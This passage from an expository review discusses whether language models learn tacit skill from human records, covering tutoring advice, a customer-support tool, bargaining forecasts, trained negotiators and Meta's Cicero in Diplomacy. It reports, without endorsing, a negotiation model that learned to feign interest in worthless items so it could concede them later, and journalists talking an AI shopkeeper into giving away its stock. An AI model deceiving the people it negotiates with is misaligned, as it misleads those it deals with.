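Cho and colleagues attribute this to particular steps in the advice. In the transcript-derived version, the tutor opens by acknowledging the pupil's effort and closes with encouragement. In the teachers' account, encouraging the pupil is only one of eleven strategies, and motivating the pupil is only one of eleven intentions. The three-step version supports this explanation. GPT-4o drew it from the same transcripts, but it has no step about caring and helped novices no more than the teachers' account did.

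The advice written without transcripts also mentions the pupil's confidence and a supportive tone, but only near the end and in general terms. About 40% of replies from novices who received it began with a phrase such as "Great job", compared with around 60% from novices who received the transcript-derived advice. An instruction to open with praise is easy to follow, which may explain much of its effect.

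However, the novice tutors in the transcripts also opened with praise, partly because of how Wang and colleagues built the data set. To find pupils' mistakes automatically, they searched for stock phrases that tutors used after a wrong answer, including "good try" and "effort", so many of the novices' replies were bound to contain praise. The experts differed mainly in what they said after the praise. One, for example, suggested drawing the cookies. The model may have described something that almost every tutor on the platform did, and that made replies score well, without identifying what set the experts apart.

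The teachers may also have left warmth out of their account because their task already called for it. Wang and colleagues had asked them from the start to make the replies more "useful and caring", and put the same instruction in every prompt when they tested models with the account. The account lists decisions to make within that task. Cho and colleagues took the steps out of that setting and gave them to a model and to novices as complete guidance. If so, the missing warmth was closer to Collins's relational tacit knowledge, which people leave unsaid because they do not realize that the listener needs it, than to something the teachers were unable to say. They could probably have answered if an interviewer had asked them how to make a discouraged child feel better.

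The account may also have been at a disadvantage because it is a scheme for classifying decisions. A beginner using it has to choose a strategy without being told when each one works. Wang and colleagues showed that this choice matters. When they gave GPT-4 a teacher's specific decisions about each exchange, such as to simplify the problem, other teachers rated its replies well above those it wrote unaided. When the researchers picked the decisions at random, the replies were worse than the unaided ones. As with Ryle's chess maxims, much of the skill is in picking the right strategy for the particular child and mistake. A guide that good teachers had written for beginners would be a fairer test of what experts can say.

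### Copied style or recovered skill

As one check on whether the model had merely picked up the style of the experts' replies, Cho and colleagues varied the number of exchanges it read. When its advice was based on one to three exchanges, scores were unstable and fell near or below those of the experts' own replies. With larger samples, scores were reliably above the experts', and adding still more exchanges made little difference. The researchers take this learning curve as evidence that the model was extracting patterns of decision-making.

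The curve shows that the model used the transcripts, but a model learning only style could produce the same shape. It might need dozens of replies to work out which phrases are typical, and then gain nothing from additional replies. The advice based on one to three exchanges also scored lower than the advice based on none. A few examples seem to have made the model rely less on its general knowledge about teaching, which was a better guide.

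In another check, the researchers replaced the transcript-derived advice with material that universities had published for tutors. Tips on teaching writing did worse, even after the researchers swapped in mathematical terms. Two sets of general tips on responding to wrong answers, which are the kind of explicit description common on the web, did about as well overall as the advice from 320 exchanges. The transcript-derived advice did better than the general tips when the model could search all 420 training exchanges instead of reading 320 in its prompt.

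Transcript-derived advice scored higher on usefulness than the two sets of general tips, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, but one set of tips scored higher on caring. Its clear advantage over the teachers' account was in caring. The transcripts therefore supplied some useful guidance on teaching math that the general tips lacked, and some warmth that the teachers' account lacked. A further test could combine the teachers' account with a page of general tips. If the combination matched the transcript-derived advice, explicit descriptions would be enough to explain the result.

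The scores need some caution. Eight people who had tutored math rated a sample of 40 replies, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.71 with GPT-4o's. Agreement was strong on caring, at 0.79, but only moderate on usefulness, at 0.54. This is good enough to tell poor replies from good ones, but it does not establish that people would notice an average difference of a quarter of a point between two kinds of advice. The main findings held up when Grok, a model from another company, did the scoring.

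In an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, human judges ranked the experts higher than GPT-4o did. Teachers compared new replies with the novices' originals on a scale from −2 to 2. The experts' replies averaged 1.02, the best model's 0.84 and GPT-4's unaided replies 0.51. On the scale that Cho and colleagues used, GPT-4o's unaided replies scored about the same as the experts'. GPT-4o may have been better than GPT-4, and the earlier study limited models' replies to one sentence. But Cho and colleagues also changed the definition of usefulness so that a reply lost credit for giving away the answer. For example, when a pupil said that 15 minus 6 was 11, one expert counted down from 15 to 9 to show how to check. That reveals the answer, although a teacher might think it was just what the child needed. Neither study measured learning, because no pupil saw the experts' or the models' replies.

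The results for novices also depend on a few particular texts. Each group read one version of its advice (the model's was chosen from ten), and a different version might have placed the praise elsewhere. The benefit of the teachers' account over no guidance is uncertain, since it was not statistically significant at the 5% level in the researchers' regression check.

Finally, the expert teachers had been trained in the three-step account, recorded their choice at every step, and took two to ten minutes to write each reply. The comparison is therefore between an account and the replies of people who were following it. Anything extra in the replies is a fair sign of what the account leaves out, but the replies may not resemble what the same teachers would do with a restless child waiting.

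GPT-4o also read the transcripts in its prompt, after training. The experiment tests whether a trained model can study a record and *state* the skill in it, such as the tactics in negotiation transcripts. It does not show what a model would learn from next-token prediction on tutoring chats, or whether a model can describe behavior it has learned itself.

### A tool that learned from the best agents

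A commercial customer-support tool bears more directly on that question, because its developer trained it on the chats themselves. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied its introduction at a large American company that sells business software. The company's support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions from small-business owners in chats that last about 40 minutes, and they spend most of that time finding out what is wrong. The best agents tend to ask more questions before they offer a solution, which takes longer at first but keeps them from fixing the wrong problem.

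The developer started from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and trained it further on a large set of the company's chats. An earlier version of the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues lists the labels on each conversation: whether the agent resolved the issue, how long it took, and whether the company considered the agent a top performer. The developer gave extra weight to the top performers' chats. It then tuned the model to prefer replies that expressed empathy and offered suitable technical documents, and to avoid unprofessional language.

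Extra weight changes what a model learns in a way that the chess models of the previous section could not match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that top agents handle 20% of chats. Faced with a vague complaint, they ask a diagnostic question 70% of the time, while other agents do so 30% of the time and otherwise propose a fix at once. Ordinary next-token prediction leads to the average:

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38%

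At a low temperature, the model would propose a fix every time, because that is what most agents do. Now let each top agent's chat count six times as much as anyone else's:

(0.2 × 6 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 6 + 0.8) = 1.08 / 2 = 54%

When better agents get more weight, the diagnostic question becomes the most probable move. Weighting can correct a mistake that most people in the data make, which a simple vote cannot. But it requires a sound measure of skill, and it copies the top agents' irrelevant habits along with their useful ones.

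During a chat, the tool showed the agent, but not the customer, suggested replies and links to the company's internal technical documents. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

### Who gained from it

The company introduced the tool gradually, mainly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter. Only two people ran the training sessions, and the budget capped the number of users, so agents on the same team gained access at different times. The data cover 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 received access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this staggered timing to estimate the tool's effect with the equation

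y_it = α_i + δ_t + β·AI_it + γ·X_it + ε_it

Here y_it is the number of issues that agent *i* resolved per hour in month *t*. α_i is the agent's usual level, δ_t captures anything that affected everyone that month, such as tax season, and X_it accounts for time in the job. AI_it equals 1 if the agent had access and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of access. ε_it is whatever remains unexplained. The method compares each agent's change after gaining access with the change among agents who did not yet have it.

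Access raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 0.30, a 15% gain from a base of 1.97. Agents finished chats almost four minutes sooner and handled more of them at once. The share of issues they resolved and customer satisfaction scores hardly changed.

Managers chose which agents got access first, and those agents were already more productive than the ones who never got it. The equation controls for lasting differences of that kind, but not for managers picking agents who were about to improve. Using the date when the first member of an agent's team gained access, instead of the agent's own date, raised the estimate to 0.55. For 22 agents the company had picked at random for an early pilot, the estimate was 0.20, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

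The gains varied widely between agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more issues per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Agents in their first month gained about 0.7 issues per hour, and agents with more than a year's experience gained nothing. New agents who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 issues per hour in two months, while others took eight to ten months to reach that level.

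We would expect this pattern if the tool passed on what the best agents did, since those agents would have little to learn from it. Their resolution rates and satisfaction scores even fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool's recommendations may have distracted them or tempted them to send an adequate reply instead of a better one of their own. But any useful reference tool would also help beginners most, so we cannot tell from the pattern alone what this tool passed on.

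### What agents kept when the tool failed

When the system occasionally broke down and stopped making suggestions, agents who had used it still finished chats about 15% to 25% faster than before they had it. This suggests that they had learned from the suggestions, because agents who were only copying them should have returned to their old speed. After one month of use, agents in an outage were not much faster than they had been originally, but after three months they were.

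Agents who had followed many suggestions in their first month kept their speed during outages, while those who had mostly ignored them showed no improvement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that people learn by trying an unfamiliar approach and seeing how the customer responds. An agent who never recaps the problem or shows much enthusiasm has no chance to discover that customers like these things.

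Outages were rare, so these estimates are noisy, and the chats that arrived during them may have differed from the usual ones. The researchers could measure how long these chats took, but not whether agents resolved the issue. Still, the outages rule out one simple explanation of the tool's effect, that clicking on a ready-made reply is faster than typing, because agents had no ready-made replies to click on during an outage.

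### What changed in agents' language

Changes in agents' wording show more directly what they picked up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues converted each agent's messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how similar the lists were on a scale where 1 means identical. They measured overall similarity rather than searching for set phrases because the skill they were looking for was tacit.

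Before agents had access to the tool, each agent's messages had a steady similarity of 0.67 from one month to the next. This similarity dropped after they gained access, and it dropped more for less skilled agents. At the same time, the similarity between the messages of the least and most skilled agents rose from 0.55 to 0.61. That is a sizable change, since even a skilled agent's own messages from before and after access had a similarity of only 0.67.

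The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, since the topics that customers raise also affect the wording. Both groups were also taking suggestions from the same tool, and two people who paste from one source will sound more alike even if neither learns anything from the other. The larger change among weaker agents is consistent with them moving toward the stronger ones, but messages sent during outages, when agents saw no suggestions, would make a better test. If weaker agents still wrote more like top agents in those messages, copying could not be the reason.

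The sentiment of customers' messages improved by half a standard deviation, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost 25%. Better social skill is one possible explanation, but there are others. The developer had separately tuned the tool to prefer empathetic replies, so some of the warmth may have come from that post-training and not from top agents' chats. The tool also made agents' English clearer and more idiomatic, especially in the Philippines, and GPT-3 could write fluent English before it was trained on any support chats. The measured sentiment of the agents' own messages barely rose, though it was already close to the top of the scale.

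### Social skill or technical fixes

A skeptic could accept all of these results and still doubt that the tool taught any social skill, because it may mainly have told inexperienced agents which setting to change. Much of the job is technical, the tool linked directly to the company's documentation, and a top agent's chats contain correct fixes as well as tactful phrases. An agent who has seen a fix several times will remember it when the tool is down, and customers will be more polite if their software is fixed sooner.

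The results by topic partly support this reading. Payroll and account access make up half of all chats, and the tool shortened those by about 10%. It shortened chats on moderately rare topics the most, by 14%, and chats on the rarest topics by 11%. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues held a topic's overall frequency constant, agents gained most on the problems they had personally seen least. The researchers note that links to documentation may be especially valuable when an agent would otherwise have to search for the answer. Tact should matter about equally for common and rare problems, whereas missing technical knowledge matters most for problems an agent has rarely seen.

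The 10% reduction on routine topics is harder for the skeptic to explain. Even new agents usually know how to reset a password, so a lookup tool should save them little time there. The remaining gain could come from typing faster, writing clearer English, or handling the conversation better, such as by asking the right question first. Typing speed cannot explain the gains during outages, but the study does not separate outage chats by topic, so those gains may not have extended to routine problems.

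Diagnosis also makes the two readings hard to separate. An agent who asks a frustrated customer three questions before offering help must know which faults are likely and keep the customer patient. A document can list the faults, but the timing and phrasing of the questions appear mainly in the chats. If agents learned this combination from the tool, they learned more than documented fixes, even though the result was a technical repair.

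The study compares agents who had the whole tool with agents who had none, so it cannot separate these ingredients. Testing a version of the tool that showed only links would measure the value of documentation. Testing one that gave every agent's chats equal weight would show whether favoring top performers makes any difference, which the design assumes but the study did not show. Researchers could also answer part of the question from the existing chats by counting how many questions agents ask before they propose a fix, and checking whether weaker agents ask more after months with the tool, including when the tool is down.

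Future chats will be less suitable for such tests. Over time, the most skilled agents followed more of the tool's suggestions, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. The developer uses these agents' conversations to train the tool further. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign that the tool got worse during the study, but they warn that it may perform less well on new problems if these agents contribute fewer ideas of their own.

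## Bargaining: predicting people's choices and making good ones

Researchers can use bargaining to test how well a model predicts people's choices separately from how well it bargains. In their experiments, models that predict people well often bargain badly, and post-training seems to make the predictions worse.

### Forecasting decisions with base and post-trained models

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how well 120 pairs of models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game. Each pair consisted of a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer, and the models ranged from about 135 million to 72 billion parameters.

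In the bargaining games (1,788 decisions), two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that usually loses value with each round. In the negotiation games (1,182 decisions), a buyer and a seller exchange prices for a single item, and either can end the talks by trading with someone else for no gain. In each of the 20 rounds of the persuasion games (3,180 decisions), a seller recommends a product, and a buyer who cannot see its quality decides whether to buy it. The other 3,900 decisions come from ten-round versions of two standard "matrix games", the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes. In the first, each player gains by betraying the other, but both lose if both do it. In the second, the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one.

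For each decision, Shapira and colleagues gave the model the rules and the history of the game, followed by an unfinished answer that the next word would complete. They then read off the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, in a single pass and without letting it write or reason. For a decision to accept or reject an offer, the forecast is

p_accept = p("accept") / (p("accept") + p("reject"))

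If a model gives "accept" a probability of 30% and "reject" 20%, with the rest spread over irrelevant words, its forecast is a 60% chance of acceptance. The researchers calculated the correlation between these forecasts and the actual decisions, counting an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison.

Base models won 213 of 235 valid comparisons: 75 of 79 in bargaining, 25 of 26 in negotiation, 32 of 36 in persuasion and 81 of 94 in the repeated matrix games. The correlations themselves were modest. Here are those for two of the larger pairs, including results from two simpler settings:

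| Setting | Gemma 3 27B, base | Gemma 3 27B, post-trained | Qwen2.5 72B, base | Qwen2.5 72B, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.23 | −0.07 |
| Negotiation | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.24 | −0.13 |
| Persuasion | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Repeated matrix games | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| One-shot matrix games | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.11 | 0.02 |
| Lotteries | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

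Some of these figures did not count toward the 235 comparisons. Shapira and colleagues left out a pair if either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid answers, or if neither reached a correlation of 0.3. The first rule excluded Gemma's persuasion result, and the second excluded Qwen's results in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. Without the filters, base models still won more often, but by about 4:1 (380 wins to 100 losses) rather than nearly 10:1.

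At least one model's correlation reached 0.5 in only four of those 480 comparisons. This result is better than it looks, because people are not fully predictable. Suppose people accept half of all offers 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. A forecaster who knew these probabilities would have a correlation of only 0.6. However, a high correlation does not mean the probabilities are accurate. A model that put those chances at 2% and 1% would also score 0.6, since correlation measures only whether forecasts rise and fall with people's choices.

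Prompt format does not explain the result. Base models won by about five to one when both models received plain text, and also when both received the chat format that only post-trained models had learned to use. Across ten wordings of the prompt, including an instruction to predict what a participant had decided, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation.

The human players faced language models. Players in the first three kinds of game saw only a name such as "Alice", and players in the matrix games knew that their opponent might be artificial. A model therefore produced half of each record, and people might behave differently with one another. The games also involve less social skill than their names suggest. Base models had a similar advantage in negotiations with and without written messages, so the advantage seems to come mainly from following the sequence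 of offers, not from reading tone.

### Why post-training might spoil a forecast

Base models lost their advantage in simpler settings. Post-trained models won 62 of 90 comparisons on choices between two lotteries, where there is no opponent, and 57 of 71 on matrix games played once. They also won 61 of 93 in the first round of the bargaining games, but base models won 82 of 86 from the second round onward.

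Some of these reversals are better supported than others. Post-trained models also led in the first round of negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23), but chance could explain such small leads. The researchers could not run this first-round test on the repeated matrix games, because everyone makes their first decision in one of the same two situations. In the one-shot games, the correlations listed for individual models are near zero for both kinds of model, and none reaches 0.3, the minimum for a comparison to count in the repeated games. Post-trained models may therefore have won there while predicting about as poorly as the models they beat.

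Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training moves a model's predictions toward behavior that people approve of. Human raters tend to reward answers that are fair, cooperative and polite, but real players also bluff and retaliate after several rounds together. In a one-shot game or a lottery, there are no earlier rounds to retaliate for, and people's choices are closer to the textbook choice.

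A standard result about post-training shows how this could happen. If developers reward approved answers while also penalizing the model for moving away from its base version, the ideal outcome is

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Here π₀(x) is the base model's probability for answer *x*, r(x) is the answer's reward, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seller has made three insulting offers and then a reasonable one. The base model expects 30% of buyers to accept, because many are angry by now. If raters prefer the gracious answer, and its reward exceeds that of a refusal by 2β, the forecast becomes

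0.3 × e² / (0.3 × e² + 0.7) = 76%

Several post-trained models have correlations near or below zero, which suggests that the push toward acceptance is stronger in some situations than in others, perhaps where people have been provoked. With a uniform push, the offers that people were most likely to accept would still get the highest forecasts, so the correlation would mostly survive. Overconfidence may also contribute, because small differences between offers disappear if a model puts nearly every forecast close to 0% or 100%. Comparing only the order of the forecasts would help to separate these explanations.

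Post-training has not simply damaged the models, or they would do worse at lotteries too. Both models in a pair start from the same training text, including whatever it says about negotiation, so they differ in which behavior they express.

The result gives some support to the idea that next-token prediction picks up how people behave, but it doesn't show that the base models learned this from behavioral traces. They could have learned some of it from explicit descriptions, since many books explain that people reject unfair splits and repay betrayal with betrayal. A simple rule based on these ideas, such as predicting that people accept any offer of at least half, might achieve a similar correlation. A model's forecasts would be evidence of finer knowledge only if they beat such rules.

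### Negotiators trained to imitate and to win

An older study comes closer to excluding explicit descriptions of bargaining tactics. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks from scratch solely on 5,808 conversations between paid online workers, so the networks could not have learned their tactics from a manual. In this respect, the experiment is the closest conversational equivalent of training a chess model on moves alone.

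Pairs of workers had to divide five to seven books, hats and balls between them. Each worker saw how many points each item was worth to them, but not to their partner. All the items together were worth 10 points to each worker, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The record of each conversation included one worker's values and the final division, so the network had information that most chat logs lack.

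The first version learned only to imitate. Given a player's values and the conversation so far, it predicted the next word. The researchers then tried two ways of directing it toward a high score. In reinforcement learning, the model practiced against a fixed copy of the imitation model, and training made the choices that led to good scores more likely. In planning, the model drafted ten possible replies, simulated five complete continuations of the conversation after each, and sent the reply with the best average result. Lewis and colleagues tested all versions on people who believed they were dealing with another person:

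| Version | Model's average score | Human partner's average score | Conversations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The imitation model predicted people's words better than the version trained by reinforcement learning, but it was a poor negotiator. It scored over a point lower than its human partners, and below the 6.0 average of the people it had learned from. Picking the most common move among many players helped the chess models beat the players they learned from, but the same tendency can hurt a negotiator.

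Lewis and colleagues point out that there are fewer ways to agree than to make a counteroffer. Suppose that 40% of people accept an offer and all begin with "Deal", while the other 60% make counteroffers that begin with four different words, each used by 15%. The researchers ran the model at a temperature of 0.5, which squares each probability and rescales the results. The chance of "Deal" becomes

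0.4² / (0.4² + 4 × 0.15²) = 0.16 / 0.25 = 64%

The model now accepts far more often than people do, although it has learned their behavior perfectly. The researchers found that it was too willing to compromise. Its conversations with people averaged 5.3 turns, compared with 7.2 for the version with both reinforcement learning and planning.

Planning raised the imitation model's score without further training. The simulated conversations came from the model's own predictions of what each side would say, so the model already contained some of the knowledge needed to bargain well. Its ordinary output did not use that knowledge, just as Maia-2, when playing chess at low ratings, did not use the information it contained about threats on the board.

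Planning is only as good as the predictions it relies on. The version with both methods beat the imitation model by 8.3 points to 4.2 and reached a deal 94.4% of the time, often by rephrasing the same demand until the imitation model gave in. People were more likely to walk away, even though this left them with no points. In conversations that ended in a deal, the version with both methods beat its human partners by 8.0 to 7.1, but it lost most of the benefit through failed talks. It also learned to feign interest in items that were worthless to it so that it could concede them later.

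### Extracting moves from transcripts

Researchers can also use transcripts to work out which moves led to good results, then give a model those moves as advice. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *METRO*, did this with 6,682 conversations in which people haggled over second-hand goods and 1,017 in which one person asked another to donate to the charity Save the Children. They say they aim to capture the tacit knowledge in these conversations.

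The METRO system first labels each message from the buyer or fundraiser with a move, such as an emotional appeal. A language model then judges from the other person's reply whether the message helped, and writes a general rule. One rule is that a buyer who meets a firm price should offer something concrete in return, such as immediate pickup. If the buyer instead repeated the low price and got nowhere, the rule is to avoid doing that.

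METRO next groups similar situations. It sorts the conversations up to each point by their meaning, into 80 groups for haggling and 150 for charity appeals. For each group, it builds a tree in which every branch is a sequence of moves that someone made from that situation onward. Each point on a branch gets the score

S = p_low + 0.2·V + 0.05·log(1 + n)

where *n* is how many recorded sequences passed through that point, V is the average value of their outcomes, and p_low is a cautious estimate of their success rate. The caution matters because a rare sequence may succeed by luck. A sequence that worked three times out of three gets a p_low of 0.44, while one that worked 80 times out of 100 gets 0.71. The value of a branch is the sum of its scores, and METRO keeps only the best branches.

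During a new conversation, METRO finds the most similar group of situations and retrieves five rules for the next move and one branch as a longer plan. GPT-3.5, then a several-year-old OpenAI model, adapts them to the conversation and writes the reply. Yang and colleagues tested METRO and seven other methods, each time on 200 simulated sellers or donors with different personalities. The table shows results for METRO and four of the others. The third column shows how far the final price moved from the seller's target toward the buyer's, with a failed negotiation counted as zero.

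| Method | Haggling: deals reached | Haggling: average movement toward the buyer's price | Charity: donations won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 18.5% | 0.154 | 62.0% |
| Feedback from a second model (ICL-AIF) | 32.5% | 0.231 | 61.5% |
| Search through simulated replies (GDP-Zero) | 49.5% | 0.125 | 66.0% |
| Rules from simulated conversations (PRINCIPLES) | 48.5% | 0.149 | 77.0% |
| METRO | 57.5% | 0.189 | 78.0% |

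METRO reached the most deals, but its lead over the next-best method was only 16 conversations out of 200 in haggling and two in charity appeals. If the conversations were independent, chance could explain both leads. METRO also did not get the best prices. Dividing the third column by the second gives the average movement in negotiations that ended in a deal, which is 0.33 for METRO and 0.83 for plain instructions. METRO seems to have made more deals partly by paying more. Even with failed negotiations counted as zero, ICL-AIF did better for the buyer than METRO.

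A trial with people had similar results but was very small. Five volunteers from the researchers' own group and their colleagues haggled with each system. METRO reached a deal in 48.3% of conversations and PRINCIPLES in 46.7%, a difference of about one conversation in 60.

METRO's advice also may not have come from human experts. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the people in the transcripts were probably ordinary users, not professional negotiators or fundraisers. They also tested advice built from three sets of 500 haggling transcripts. Poor human transcripts led to deals in 31.5% of negotiations, good ones in 44.0%, and transcripts written by GPT-5 in 50.0%, though prices were slightly better for the buyer with the good human transcripts. The quality of the examples clearly made a difference, but the researchers had picked the good ones using standard ideas about negotiation, such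 as gradual concessions with reasons, so they were already relying on an explicit description of skill.

The design leaves little room for tacit knowledge. The rules for the next move are a language model's own generalizations, which may draw on negotiation advice in its training text. The longer plans come directly from sequences of human moves. Leaving them out improved the results in haggling, where the recorded sequences were repetitive, but worsened them in charity appeals. Advice from the haggling transcripts won donations in 75.5% of charity conversations, compared with 78.0% for advice from the charity transcripts, so much of it was probably general advice about persuasion that an ordinary manual could supply.

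### Current models at the table with people

More recent models need no special training to negotiate, and some get better deals than the people they face. In one experiment in *PieArena* (2026), people negotiated with a language model over a deal valued in dollars. Each side's gain was how much more the deal was worth to it than its best alternative. People took 39.7% of the combined gains (95% confidence interval 35.5% to 44.2%). In a hiring negotiation, however, they took 53.8%, and the difference from an equal split was not statistically significant.

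These results show that language models are not bound to be weak negotiators. They show little about where the skill comes from, because the models have been trained on both manuals and transcripts and have also been through post-training. A model may also match human results by negotiating differently. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) placed people and language models in the same trading game and found similar total gains. According to a summary in *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), the models made cautious offers that were usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. The models also accepted most of the offers they received.

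The other side can exploit this willingness to agree. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how Wall Street Journal journalists talked an AI shopkeeper into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. One anecdote does not show how often such failures occur, but it shows that good results against ordinary opponents may not hold against determined ones.

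Agents can also trade well with only a rough idea of what people want. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees each brought a book to give away and chatted with a Claude model for five minutes about their reading. The model's ranking of the available books agreed with the person's own on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude agents haggled with one another on the employees' behalf, and Anthropic concluded that they traded well. The market's shortcomings arose mainly because the agents knew too little about the employees' tastes. The choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did.

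### Why good prediction need not give good bargaining

The reverse case, in which a model understands the other side but gains nothing from it, appears most clearly in an experiment on car sales. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the Qwen3 model negotiate ten terms, including price, delivery date, color and warranty. They randomly varied how much each term mattered to each side. In some negotiations, they gave one or both sides a ranked list of the other's priorities. They ran 100 negotiations in each condition and scored the deals from 0, the point at which a side would walk away, to 1, its ideal outcome.

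When only the seller had such a list, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719, while the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The buyer's gain is clear, but the seller's loss is small enough that it could be chance. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal also rose, from 13% to 22%. The list should have helped the seller, because a seller who knows that the buyer wants a long warranty above all can offer one in return for a higher price.

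Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before each offer, so Cosentino and colleagues could check its statements about the other side's priorities. When the buyer's prompt listed the seller's priorities, more than 70% of the buyer's statements about the main ones were correct by the middle of the negotiation. This shows that the model's reasoning reflected the list, but it is not strong evidence of social insight. Even models without the list did better than chance.

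The models did not ask for enough in return for their concessions. For every offer in which a model conceded something it believed the other side wanted, the researchers measured whether the same offer improved the terms the model cared about most. On average, those terms improved little or not at all, and the informed side tended to do worst. Sellers moved toward what they thought the buyer wanted, so with better information they could identify more precisely what to give away. Buyers held back, so a general habit of agreeing cannot be the whole explanation. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much price mattered to either side.

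Cosentino and colleagues then required each model, before every offer, to name something it would concede and something it wanted in exchange. This did not make the deals more efficient, and among informed models the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. The models could state a sensible trade at each step, as Ryle's chess player could recite a maxim, but they did not combine these trades into a good negotiation.

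Both sides in this experiment were models from 2025, but newer ones show a similar gap. Of the 13 models in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), Grok 4.20 most accurately inferred what kind of opponent it faced, yet it earned only a middling share of the available gains. All 13 did worse when the opponent's messages contained informative cues. Friendly messages led them to concede too much, and pressure made their behavior erratic.

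To turn a forecast into a good move, a negotiator has to compare the likely results of several possible moves:

best move = the *a* that maximizes Σ_y p(y | a) · u(a, y)

Here *y* is the other side's response, p(y | a) is the forecast of that response if the negotiator makes move *a*, and u(a, y) is how good the result would be. Next-token prediction trains only the forecast. It does not specify whose interests u should represent or train the model to choose the move with the highest total. In Lewis and colleagues' experiment, planning supplied both the interests and the method of choosing a move.

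This calculation can go wrong even when the forecasts fit the record perfectly. In an invented example, a buyer values the bicycle at $400 and is considering three offers.

| Offer | Gain if accepted | Accepted in the records | Expected gain, judging by the records | Accepted if made to any seller | True expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $350 | $50 | 90% | $45 | 90% | $45 |
| $320 | $80 | 70% | $56 | 70% | $56 |
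| $280 | $120 | 58% | $70 | 25% | $30 |

If most buyers in the records offer $350, a model that imitates them will also offer $350, even though $320 would be better. A model that chooses by the success rates in the records will offer $280, which is even worse than $350.

The low offer looks good because of a hidden variable, which is whether the seller is in a hurry. Suppose that a quarter of sellers need to sell quickly, and that 70% of them accept $280, compared with 10% of other sellers. Experienced buyers phone first to find out who is in a hurry, and mostly save the low offer for those sellers. If 80% of the $280 offers in the records went to hurried sellers, the recorded success rate is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 58%. The same offer would succeed only 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 25% of the time if buyers made it to every seller.

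The chat log contains the offer but not the phone call. A model could predict every recorded reply as well as the text allows and still make the offer at the wrong time. METRO's branch values could mislead in the same way, since a sequence of moves may have a high success rate only because people used it on sellers who were already willing. More transcripts of the same kind would not solve the problem. That would require records of what the buyers knew, or the results of making the low offer to sellers chosen at random.

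## Diplomacy: when the record omits what players intend

Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe on the eve of the First World War. Seven players each control one power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. They compete for 34 "supply centers", and a player who holds 18 wins outright. Each turn, the players exchange private messages in pairs, then simultaneously submit orders for their armies and fleets. An attack usually fails unless another unit supports it, so players need one another's help, but no promise is binding. For example, Germany can agree to support an English attack and then invade England instead.

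Records of online Diplomacy games contain every message, every order and the result, so a reader can check each promise against what the player did next. They do not show what the player intended when making the promise. A player who promised peace and then attacked may have lied or may have changed plans later.

### How Cicero learned to negotiate

In 2022, Meta presented Cicero, the first AI system to play Diplomacy with messages at a human level. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) describe how it worked in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. They had an archive of 40,408 games from the website webDiplomacy, containing about 12.9 million messages.

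The researchers started with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model already trained on internet text, and trained it further to predict each player's messages from the earlier conversations, the state of the board and the sender's rating. This kind of training teaches a model only to imitate, so they added another input, called an intent. It listed the orders that the sender and recipient would most likely give if the conversation ended right after the message.

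The archive doesn't record players' intents, so the researchers trained a second model to infer them. They trained it to predict orders from conversations in which an automatic lie detector had classified the player as truthful, then gave it each conversation only up to the message in question. The orders that players eventually gave were unreliable for this purpose because some players lied and others changed their plans after later messages. On a small test of how well the intents matched the messages, the second model's intents scored 97%, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

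An intent of this kind reflects the plan a player professes in a message. If Germany promised to stay out of Denmark while planning to invade, the reconstructed intent would probably be for Germany to stay out. Cicero's language model could therefore learn how people express a plan, but the intents gave it little help in learning when people hide one.

During a game, a planning module chose the intents. To forecast another player's orders, it combined an imitation model's prediction with an estimate of how much each action would benefit that player. In simplified form, the forecast was

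π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

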